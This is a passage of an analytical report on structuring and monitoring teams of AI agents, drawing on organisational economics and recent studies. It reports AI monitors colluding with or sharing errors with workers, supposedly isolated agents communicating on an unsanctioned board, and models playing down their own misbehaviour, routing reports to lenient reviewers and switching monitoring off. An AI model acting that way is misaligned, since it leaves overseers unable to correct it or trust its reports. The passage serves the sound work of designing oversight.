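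In equilibrium, an expert who supervises AI agents earns her span multiplied by her lead over them in knowledge. If *h* is 0.1, the expert can solve 95% of problems and her agents can solve 60%, she has a span of 25 and a lead of 35 percentage points, so she earns the value of 8.75 finished tasks. She earns 7.5 with agents that can solve 80%, 5 with agents that can solve 90%, and nothing with agents that can solve 95%. Each extra point of expertise is worth more when her agents are better, as complementarity implies, but her lead is smaller. Her earnings also fall partly because the rent on the agents rises with their ability.

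No firm in the economic model uses the same AI in both layers, because the one on top couldn't solve any problem that the one below can't. This counts against giving every role the same AI model, at least when the supervisor's job is to answer questions. The argument is weaker for real AI models, which sometimes solve a problem on a second attempt, and it doesn't apply to a supervisor that plans.

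In an extension with several AI systems, Ide and Talamàs find that only the best one remains in use if all of them need similar amounts of computing power. A weaker one can remain in use alongside it if it is substantially cheaper to run. The 80-fold price gap between Haiku and Fable easily counts as substantial. The twofold gap between Opus and Fable gives much less reason to build a hierarchy from those two.

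### When someone has to check the work

The agents in that model never make a mistake without knowing it. If real ones do, someone else has to look at the work, and the span formula needs another term. Suppose the expert checks every task at a cost of *v*, catches every failure and then spends *h* on fixing each one:

$$n = \frac{1}{v + h(1-F)}$$

With *h* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.05, workers who solve 80% allow a span of 14 instead of 50, and workers who solve 60% allow 11 instead of 25. Better workers still increase the span, but by much less than before. Even perfect workers would allow a span of only 20, because the expert can't know their work is correct without reading it.

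*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models this problem more fully. A firm has human workers and human experts who can solve every problem. It can add AI that produces plausible but wrong answers, and people check everything the AI does. The firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be, since more knowledgeable workers earn higher wages.

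In one arrangement, the AI performs the easiest tasks, and the workers check its work, redo the bad results and handle the remaining tasks. This saves labour only if checking a task and sometimes redoing it takes less time than doing it by hand. As the AI takes over more tasks, the span (the number of workers per expert) first narrows, because the firm needs fewer workers while the experts still get as many hard cases. Later it widens, because the firm hires workers who know more and ask for help less often. The early narrowing can be slight. With one of the paper's illustrative sets of costs and a 20% error rate, the span falls from 3.37 without AI to 3.25 when the AI handles 40% of tasks, then rises to 6.5 when it handles 80%.

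In another arrangement, the AI answers the workers' questions and a human expert checks every job done with its help. This is worthwhile only if

$$v + q\,h < h$$

where *q* is the share of AI answers that are wrong. The AI also has to cover enough of the questions. If a consultation takes 0.8 units of the expert's time and a check takes 0.3, the firm could tolerate an error rate of up to 62.5%. If checking took as long as answering, it could tolerate none.

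With those times, the paper's example wages and a 20% error rate, the span drops from 3.6 to 2.2 as soon as the firm adopts the AI. Because help is now cheaper, the firm hires workers who can solve 37% of problems on their own instead of 65%, so they need help far more often. The span recovers as the AI improves, but only to about 3.5 even when the AI can answer nearly every question. Cutting the error rate to 5% would raise that to 4.1. A developer does the same thing when it switches to weaker workers because consulting a strong model has become cheap. The switch may well save money, but it means more calls to the strong model.

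Banerjee and Singh predict wider spans, probably because their model treats unreliability as a cost attached to each agent, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as work that takes up someone's time.

Xu and colleagues also assume that people can verify only what they know how to do, so whoever checks the AI must know how to do its tasks. If that holds for models, a weak monitor can't reliably check a strong worker. The assumption is plausible for errors involving a subtle accounting rule, but much less so for a deleted file, which a weak model can recognise even if it couldn't write the program.

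How far Garicano's advice applies to AI workers therefore depends on the cost of checking their work. Where a test suite can expose most honest errors for almost nothing, using weak workers under a scarce strong expert is still good value even if they rarely ask for help, though tests may not catch a worker that games them. Where the strong model has to read every transcript at 52 cents each, two checks cost about as much as one Fable session, and much of the saving from cheap workers disappears. In the example where 10% of tasks fail unnoticed, reading everything would still be worth it if each hidden fault did more than $5.20 of damage and the strong model caught them all. A cheaper option is to have a monitor choose which transcripts the strong model reads, so that escalation no longer depends on the worker's assessment of its own work.

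## Hierarchical agency: when the overseer sides with the overseen

A monitor that picks which transcripts the strong model reads may have a reason to hold some back, and nobody will read those. Economists have studied this problem in human organisations since the 1980s. They call it *collusion* when an overseer and the person overseen act together against the interest of their employer. Much of the later work draws on the model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985).

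### What a supervisor can hide

Tirole's hierarchy has an owner at the top, a production engineer in the middle and a worker at the bottom. The worker makes parts, and the number of faulty ones depends partly on the worker's effort. The owner can't see that effort, only that the parts have arrived. The engineer tests a sample and reports how many parts were faulty, but can forge evidence to make that number smaller.

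As long as the owner can see every payment in the firm, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that he gains nothing by lying. But she also docks the worker's pay for each reported fault, so the worker would gladly pay the engineer to report fewer. If the two can make a deal that she can't see, they will send her whichever report earns them the most money together and split it. In the parts example, every report then understates the faults, and she would do better not to hire an engineer.

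The result is this bleak because the owner learns nothing about quality on her own. Tirole notes that if she can observe some outcome related to quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and give him a reason to be hard on the worker. Tirole also expects most bribes to be something other than money. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cites the sociologist Crozier's study of the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency. Foremen there mostly sided with their employees, and it was very hard to get information out of them.

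The owner can also outbid the bribe. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, gives a simple version of how this works. An able manager can pass himself off as a mediocre one, and to stop him the owner has to leave him some extra pay, *U*. An auditor finds proof of the manager's ability with probability *p*. He can hide the proof but can't forge it. Reporting it costs the manager *U*, so the manager will pay up to *U* for silence. Secret payments lose some of their value on the way, which makes the bribe worth only *kU* to the auditor, with *k* between 0 and 1. The owner therefore has to offer him *kU* for the proof. If output stays the same, she can expect to save

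$$p\,U - p\,kU = p\,(1-k)\,U$$

before she pays the auditor's basic cost. With *U* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, she saves 4. A perfectly informed auditor (*p* = 1) would raise that to 5, and halving *k* would raise it to 6. If *k* is 1, even a perfect auditor saves her nothing. What the auditor can find out and how hard he is to bribe multiply each other, so an owner who pays only for skill may be wasting her money.

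Training can have the same effect on AI agents as a bribe, even though they have no money to offer each other. A supervisor that is rewarded when the team finishes tasks gains from every fault that stays hidden, just as the workers do. The closest equivalent to the engineer's fixed wage is a monitor that was never rewarded in training for reporting no faults.

Tirole's other remedies are easier to apply in software than in a firm. He argues that long relationships help coalitions hold together, which would explain why organisations hire outside consultants and keep independent corps of civil servants who move around. A developer can check each transcript with a new monitor that has no memory of earlier ones. He also argues that organisations guard against coalitions by using impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion. A developer could, for example, require a monitor to report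 every deleted file, however good the worker's explanation.

### A cheap auditor and an honest one

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models an owner who can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditor routinely and an external one at random.

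A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why occasional checks can be enough. Suppose an internal auditor gains *G* by hiding a fault and loses *L* if an external check exposes him. If external checks cover a random share *q* of cases, hiding the fault stops paying when

$$q\,L \ge G \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{G}{L}$$

If hiding a fault gains 10 and the penalty for being caught is 100, checking 10% of cases removes the gain. For the billing team, that means checking 100 transcripts out of a thousand. At Claude Fable 5.2's 52 cents a transcript, the checks cost $52 instead of $520 for all thousand. This assumes that the external checker always finds the fault. If it finds only half, it has to cover 20% of cases, which reduces the savings from using a weaker, cheaper checker.

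A heavier penalty for the auditor reduces the number of checks needed at no extra cost, but a heavier penalty for the manager increases it. Kofman and Lawarrée found that raising the manager's penalty raises the bribe he can offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. Suppose the manager pays a fine *F* if his fault is discovered, and a bribed internal auditor can protect him unless an external auditor checks the case. The pair gain from a deal as long as (1 − *q*)*F* is greater than *qL*, where *q* is the chance of an external check and *L* is the internal auditor's penalty. With *L* = 100, preventing collusion requires checks on about 9% of cases if the fine is 10, and 33% if it is 50. The higher fine may stop the manager from committing the fault, but once he has committed it, he will pay more for silence. In their model, the strongest possible deterrence isn't worth having even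 when audits are free and punishments have no upper limit.

Preventing collusion also costs money when the overseer is honest. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the owner doesn't know whether her auditor is honest, so a reward for turning down bribes also goes to honest auditors, who would have turned them down anyway. She has to weigh that expense against the deterrence she would lose by letting dishonest auditors collude.

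*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) assumes that any auditor can be corrupted and sets two against each other. The owner sends both at once, and if their reports differ, she punishes the liar and rewards the other. Suppose the manager has 10 to lose. He has to bribe both auditors, so he can offer each at most 5. A punishment of 6 and a reward of 6 are then enough to deter collusion, as one auditor's payoffs show.

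| This auditor's choice | If the other reports the fault | If the other hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fault | 0 | 6 |
| Hide it for a bribe of 5 | −1 | 5 |

Reporting pays an auditor better, whatever the other does. Sending the second auditor only some of the time is cheaper, but under reasonable limits on rewards and punishments it fails if the auditors always know or never know who came first. The owner has to tell the second auditor his position some of the time, without letting the manager know whether he has been told. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect the reward for exposing him, so the manager can't profitably pay enough to keep him silent. In the 10% calculation, by contrast, the check works because the external auditor can't be bribed.

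The scheme also requires that the auditors can't talk to each other, and repeating the game makes collusion more likely. Two copies of one model that read transcripts side by side for months don't fit these conditions well. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Developers therefore can't assume that separate workers fail independently.

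### If penalties don't deter

All these schemes rely on the penalty deterring someone. It may not deter an AI agent, either because training never gave the agent anything to lose or because the agent doesn't know about the checks. Kofman and Lawarrée found auditors useful only when the manager has a lot to lose, and a worker that exists for one task has very little to lose.

If nothing deters the agents, checking 10% of transcripts finds only about 10% of the faults. Suppose 50 of the billing team's thousand tasks end badly and its monitor hides all of them. Checks on 100 random transcripts will find about 5 and miss 45. Deterrence would have made bad outcomes rarer, whereas detection alone cuts the miss rate from 100% to 90%. The developer does learn that something is wrong and can estimate from 5 faults in 100 transcripts that there are roughly 50 in the thousand, although by chance the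 sample might contain anywhere from 1 to 9. But the checks will miss a single backdoor in a thousand tasks nine times out of ten. Until someone has tested whether the threat of a check changes how a particular model behaves, it is safer to assume that checks help only by finding faults.

The evidence a check relies on also matters. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, distinguished the frequency of audits from their accuracy. Frequency makes no difference if the auditor is honest, or if he colludes but can only conceal evidence. If he can forge it, the owner benefits from both more frequent and more accurate audits. In an agent team, the software can record every command itself, so a colluding monitor can withhold what the record shows but can't change it. A summary written by the worker doesn't provide this protection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*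 (2026) cites a study of monitors that approve actions, in which every reliable way of fooling them relied on a shared source of evidence.

### Sharing mistakes instead of bribes

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applied this kind of economics to an AI supervisor that needs an incentive to look carefully. In Ray's model, better agents cost more, and matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient, the same complementarity that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg described for experts and their teams. But the model's supervisors differ only in quality, while real AI supervisors also differ in how much they resemble the workers they check.

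A monitor that would have made the same mistake as the worker can miss it when reviewing the work. The effect is the same as with a bribed engineer, but rewards and penalties won't help because the monitor isn't hiding anything. The developer has to find a monitor that makes different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement is misleading here. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A fairer measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

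$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models in fact match on 91% of the questions, κ is 0.5, and they share 55% of their errors, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model puts on each option.

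They then had nine models, without an answer key, judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Accuracy explains part of the overall pattern, because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Earlier work had found that models favour their own text, so leaderboards had left the judge out of the ranking. These results suggest that leaving out the judge isn't enough,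 because judges also favour models similar to themselves.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its own group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This is the more worrying result for a developer choosing a monitor, because a stronger monitor may also be less independent of strong workers.

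Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend on two leaderboards and in a résumé-screening test. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer was associated with 2 more percentage points of agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first, each standard deviation of accuracy in either model was also associated with about 5 more points. Using a monitor from a different company therefore removes only part of the overlap in errors.

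When Kim and colleagues used some of these models as judges, each overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same ones. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. A monitor that makes the same errors as the worker will therefore miss more of them, and one that knows less than the worker will also raise false alarms.

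Models in these comparisons can share wrong answers even if they have nothing else in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make several good models appear to share an error when all of them were right. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) addressed the first problem. They ran 38 models five times on every available question from ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted, so tempting options explain only part of the agreement.

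Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They asked each model to answer 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts contain the same patterns. Agreement beyond chance was about half as high among the pairs whose writing differed most as among the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). It barely varied with how much the answers differed in meaning (0.139 against 0.141). But with accuracy and meaning held constant, the correlation between difference in writing and agreement averaged only −0.216, so the compression test is useful for shortlisting monitors but not sufficient for approving one.

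*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews several programming studies, which are closer to a coding team's work. Ron and colleagues had three agent-written versions of a program vote on each result, which cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The gain depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

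None of this proves that a weak monitor is better than a strong one. κ corrects for accuracy, so it can rise even as the number of shared errors falls, because strong models make fewer errors. If a weak monitor errs on 40% of questions, independently of the worker, it misses 40% of the worker's mistakes. A strong monitor does worse only if it shares more than 40% of those mistakes. Most of the evidence also comes from exam questions and from models much weaker than today's. Goel and colleagues point out that they established only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable. A monitor can also share all the worker's misconceptions about tax rules and still notice that the worker copied a password.

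Goel and colleagues found one direct benefit from a weaker but different overseer. They trained strong models on weak models' answers, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which suggests that weak models contain some knowledge that stronger ones lack. The experiment tested training, however, and a monitor would have to use that knowledge to raise alarms.

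A developer can measure the overlap for any pair of worker and monitor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the pair's miss rate, which is how often the monitor accepts the worker's actual errors. To do this, the developer collects known failures from the worker and runs each candidate monitor on them. A general benchmark can't provide this rate because it scores each model alone.

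### Workers who choose their own monitor

So far the overseer has been the weak point. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested what workers do when they can decide whether to be monitored and by whom. Four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) had a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or a human one. Each worked through 150 cases designed to tempt it to follow a planted hint in a maths or science problem, use an apparently leaked answer, or tailor advice to a personal trait such as the user's age. GPT-5 then read each full session and decided whether there was anything to report.

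When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that called for it. When they had to use a monitoring tool at least once, the figure rose to 87%. When their evaluation depended on using one, the number of reports reached 147% of the cases that called for one, because the models also reported harmless cases. Pressure to report increased the number of reports but did not make them more candid. Golchin and Wetter write that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but this seems to mean that the models never labelled it high-severity. In their appendix, GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases medium or high, and the models labelled 474 of those low.

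Under pressure to report, most of the models strongly preferred the AI monitor to the human one. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter split the human monitor into a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer, whose descriptions were identical except for the name. The two DeepSeek models still reported mainly to the AI. gpt-oss-120b moved most of its reports to the junior reviewer, and Kimi K2.6 did so for two of the three kinds of misbehaviour. The senior reviewer received far fewer reports, and the lead almost none. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models pick whichever monitor they expect to be most lenient.

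The monitors' leniency is inferred from their job titles, though, as nobody measured how strict any of them was. A considerate employee also takes a small matter to a junior colleague, and the models gave roughly this reason, saying that the AI monitor was more efficient and less of a burden. Golchin and Wetter treat the explanation as invented because the tool descriptions don't mention burden, but a model could easily know that senior people's time is expensive. Some of the misbehaviour was also mild, such as taking a client's age into account, which many human advisers would think it odd not to do. But even on the charitable reading, the models misjudged which matters were small, and they took the serious cases to the most junior reviewer or to none.

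A further test blocked the first two attempts to use whichever tool the model had chosen. In the version with one AI and one human monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did. The instructions rewarded any use of a monitoring tool, including switching a monitor off, so this result may be less alarming than it looks. The differences between the models are harder to explain by the instructions, because all four models had the same ones.

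The experiment concerns models reporting on themselves, whereas Tirole's engineer has to report on somebody else. A model that plays down its own faults may or may not be willing to expose another's. To guard against the worker's side of the problem, the software that runs the team can assign the monitor and keep the controls out of the worker's reach, without using extra tokens. Workers can still report their own faults, but they shouldn't choose who reads the reports or decide how serious the faults are.

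## Strong supervisor or strong workers: two experiments that disagree

Williamson and Rosen explained why a better head improves everyone's work, but they didn't measure whether a team gains more from a better head or from better workers. Two groups of researchers have since tested this with AI models and reached opposite conclusions. One found that a small supervisor did as well with tiny workers as with large ones, provided the supervisor could reason. The other found that strong workers under a weak supervisor did better than weak workers under a strong one. Both counted correct answers, so their results concern how often tasks go wrong (*p* in the earlier formula). Neither tested whether a supervisor would notice misconduct.

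### A supervisor that reasons

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams from Qwen3, a family of open models. The supervisor had 8 or 32 billion parameters (8B or 32B), a rough measure of size, and the workers had 1.7B, 8B or 32B. One worker searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. The workers communicated only with the supervisor. The main comparison used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that often requires several steps of searching, reading and calculating. The table gives the 8B supervisor's results.

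| Size of workers | Correct when no agent reasons | Correct when only the supervisor reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 13 (7.9%) | 38 (23.0%) |
| 8B | 21 (12.7%) | 38 (23.0%) |
| 32B | 22 (13.3%) | 39 (23.6%) |

When the supervisor could reason, making its workers almost 19 times larger led to only one more correct answer. Żywot and colleagues conclude that such teams are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited". One example of bad planning came from a question about a line of dialogue in an online video. The supervisor without reasoning called a video tool that didn't exist, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With reasoning, it noticed that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search.

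Having the supervisor reason also added little time, an average of 0.6 seconds per question across five benchmarks, because a supervisor that reasoned first made fewer calls to its workers. Having the workers reason instead added 6.1 seconds and improved the results much less. On GAIA, the 8B team with a reasoning supervisor scored 23.0%, the same as a single 32B model that reasoned and used the tools itself.

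But these workers had little to do. Each call to a worker produced a single response, and the reasoning supervisor made only about 1.1 calls per question, down from 2.7. On competition maths problems, reasoning raised the score from 20% to 55% without any calls to workers, so the whole gain came from the supervisor. The GAIA test had only 165 questions, so it could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points between small and large workers.

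The evidence for a larger supervisor is weaker than the evidence for a reasoning one. Żywot and colleagues write that the supervisor's capacity drives performance, and they report moderate gains from moving to 32B. But when every agent reasoned and the workers were 8B, the 32B supervisor scored 21.2% and the 8B supervisor scored 24.8%. A developer could reasonably conclude that the supervisor should be a reasoning model, but not that it should be the most expensive model on the team.

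### Strong workers under a weak supervisor

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger study, comparing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents worked alone, worked under a supervisor, debated as equals, combined supervision and debate, or worked side by side without anyone comparing their answers.

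Nearly all of these teams used one model throughout. In a smaller test, Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 100 tasks that require finding and combining information from several websites. Each supervised team had three workers.

| Strong and weak model | Strong supervisor, weak workers | Weak supervisor, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
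| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% or 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Teams with strong workers did better in all three families, and Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that the workers' capability matters more than the supervisor's. But across the three families combined, teams with strong workers solved 86 tasks out of 300 and teams with a strong supervisor solved 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

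The paper reports two conflicting figures for the all-strong Claude team. A chart caption gives 32%, which would put the mixed team, at 42%, ten points ahead. The detailed results put the mixed team one point behind, which implies 43% for the all-strong team. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the Claude result is poor evidence that mixing strengths beats using the strong model everywhere.

On average, the mixed supervised teams trailed all-strong teams by 12.6 points, or 9.4 if the caption's figure for Claude is right. This average covers the six teams in the table and a seventh in which Gemini 2.5 Pro supervised GPT-5 workers. Although both models were strong, that team scored 17%, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with weak Gemini workers. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from models working together badly rather than from either model being weak. A monitor that only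 reads transcripts might avoid this problem, since it doesn't have to cooperate with the workers.

The two kinds of mixed team also differ in cost, because one uses a single strong model and the other uses three. If every agent did as much work as in the coding session priced earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 supervising three copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $1.04, and Haiku supervising three copies of Fable would cost $3.01. Teams with strong workers scored an average of 4 points higher in this test, but even if that gain is real, it would cost nearly three times as much.

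### How much the workers decide

The best explanation for the disagreement is probably that the workers had different jobs. Żywot and colleagues' supervisor chose each search and read a short record of the result before choosing the next. Kim, Gu and colleagues used three workers, each of which could take three steps in each of up to five rounds, for up to 45 steps in total. A worker that reads a web page, judges whether to trust it and picks the next search is doing some of the planning. If it overlooks a crucial sentence, the supervisor may never learn of it.

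*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Its teams answered the same 165 GAIA questions, but each worker could take up to 50 steps on a subtask, and under those conditions the choice of model mattered a great deal in both roles. With Gemini 3 Flash as both supervisor and workers, the team got 80.0% right. Accuracy fell to 57.0% when Qwen3-8B replaced Flash as the supervisor, and to 60.6% when Flash stayed as the supervisor but Claude Haiku 4.5 was used for the workers.

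Qwen3-8B was the more drastic replacement, because it is a very small model. Haiku 4.5 had done almost as well as Flash when each worked alone in a simple set-up (47.9% and 49.1%), yet replacing Flash workers with Haiku still lowered the team's score by 19 points. A developer who chooses workers by their general test scores could therefore badly misjudge how well the team will perform.

The same results make it hard to treat the planner's limits as a general rule. An 8B Qwen3 supervisor never scored above 25% in the GAIA results that Żywot and colleagues report, but it reached 57% with Flash workers. The tools and instructions also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the workers, but a small supervisor clearly doesn't limit every team to its own level.

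Reasoning may also explain some of the disagreement. In Żywot and colleagues' tests, worker size mattered mainly when the supervisor didn't reason, and Kim, Gu and colleagues didn't switch reasoning on and off by role. The models also differed greatly in ability, and where a strong model helps most may depend on the kind of task. All three studies are consistent with strong models helping most wherever the difficult decisions are made. The billing team's workers, with about 30 rounds per task, are much more like Ruan and colleagues' workers than like a web searcher that answers once, so the case for very weak workers doesn't easily apply to them.

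### What a supervisor adds and what it costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues also measured what teams gain from having a supervisor at all. Their best-known finding is that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under a supervisor. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text in the agents' transcripts. They don't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. When the researchers compared failure rates directly, they found a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, and independent teams failed 63%.

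The amplification factor did not significantly predict performance by itself. In an analysis of 180 combinations, it had appeared to do more damage on tasks with more tools, but that effect disappeared in the analysis of all 260. The data are weak evidence either way, because Kim, Gu and colleagues assigned each of the five team structures a single value and used it for every benchmark. This makes the factor's effect hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the structures.

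There is more direct evidence that a supervisor catches honest errors. When agents worked alone, they left out something established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Under a supervisor that combined the workers' results, this fell to 8.3%. But supervised teams finished about as many tasks on average as single agents did (46.3% and 46.6%), because supervision helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once, a supervisor raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depended on the one before, it lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%. The study's most robust finding is that coordination helps less when a single agent already does well, and tends to hurt once that agent's success rate passes about 45%. For some jobs, the cheapest allocation may be one strong agent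 and no supervisor.

Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and a supervised team took 27.7. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve for a team of *n* agents:

$$\text{turns} = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

According to this curve, doubling a team from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns, from 24 to 69, and ten agents need 157. The curve is unreliable for large teams because it comes from averages for teams of at most four agents. It also combines different kinds of team. Three agents that debated took 26.1 turns, while three that worked independently took 11.4. The billing company's workers convert separate files and don't need to talk to each other, so their turns should grow roughly in proportion to their number.

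Kim, Gu and colleagues infer from the curve that agents have too little budget left for their own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. They found a higher limit when they directly tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while supervised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. This does not necessarily contradict Rosen's prediction that a better manager can direct more people, because the whole team became stronger, not just the supervisor, and a stronger agent has less to gain from help.

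### Small supervisors trained to delegate

The weak supervisors so far have been ordinary small models given new instructions. Developers can also train a small model specifically to delegate. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to call on stronger models, including GPT-5, as well as search engines and other tools. The training rewarded it for solving the task, with adjustments for cost, speed and the user's preferences about which tools to use.

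The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, while GPT-5 scored 35.1%. The trained model was also 2.5 times as efficient. On τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of steps and still beat an agent that used GPT-5 at every step.

Untrained supervisors delegated badly. Qwen3-8B passed work to GPT-5 far too readily, regardless of cost. GPT-5 gave most of its work to GPT-5 mini, which Su and colleagues interpret as a bias toward related models. A strong supervisor therefore doesn't necessarily choose its workers well.

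The small model in ToolOrchestra supervises the team, but it is more like Garicano's production worker than his expert, because it receives each problem first and passes on the hard ones. The strong models, nominally its workers, do the expert's job. This arrangement gets the savings of a knowledge hierarchy without needing a strong model to plan, as long as training has taught the small model which problems to pass on.

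Later systems refine the training. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a 7B supervisor chooses a 7B, 14B or 32B model for each worker as part of its plan. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which of a supervisor's many decisions made a job succeed. It returns to the same point in a job, has the supervisor make a different decision, and runs the rest again. If one plan leads to more correct answers or lower costs than its alternatives, the training reinforces it. Only the supervisor is trained, and the workers stay unchanged. *E³-Orch* beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks, a modest gain over methods that included other trained supervisors.

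None of these rewards is for exposing a worker that cheats. Su and colleagues reward the supervisor when the final result passes a check, and Liu and colleagues do much the same but also reward low cost and well-formed plans. If a worker fools the check, the supervisor still earns the reward, so it gains by staying silent, like Tirole's engineer. Training a supervisor to finish more tasks could even teach it to prefer workers that cheat successfully. A developer who uses such a supervisor would still need a separate monitor.

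Training doesn't always make a small supervisor the cheaper choice, either. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash supervising, which raised its GAIA score with Flash workers from 57.0% to 68.5%. The fine-tuned supervisor also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. A team with Flash as supervisor and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the workers answered 112 questions correctly, one fewer than the fine-tuned Qwen team, at $0.14 per question. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a good model, and it was the cheapest of the five they tested working alone. Workers account for most of the cost in such a team, so using a good, low-priced model for them can save more than using a tiny supervisor.

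## AgentCARD: planner, executor and verifier tested across five kinds of task

The studies that disagree about supervisor strength used different teams and different tasks, so either could explain the disagreement. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, kept the team the same and varied the task. In their test suite, AgentCARD, a planner model writes a plan and an executor model carries it out. They tested all 16 pairings of four commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7), along with self-hosted open models.

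The tasks came from five existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents use many different software tools; in MedAgentBench, they use a medical records system; and in FinanceBench, they read financial documents. IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad maths problems, for which the executor can use Python, and SWE-bench Lite consists of bugs in real programs.

The planner corresponds to the supervisor and the executor to the worker, but the planner does only the first part of a supervisor's job. It reads the task and the list of tools, then writes numbered steps that name the tool and inputs for each. It doesn't watch the work, so it can't correct the executor or send back a bad result. AgentCARD therefore measures only the part of a supervisor's value that comes from planning.

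### What each role costs

The executor reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes. In one set of FinanceBench runs, the average plan was 634 tokens long, while the executor read 239,071 tokens per task because it received the growing transcript again at every step. The token ratio exaggerates the difference in cost because output tokens cost more than input tokens. The executor cost a median of about 6 times as much per task as the planner.

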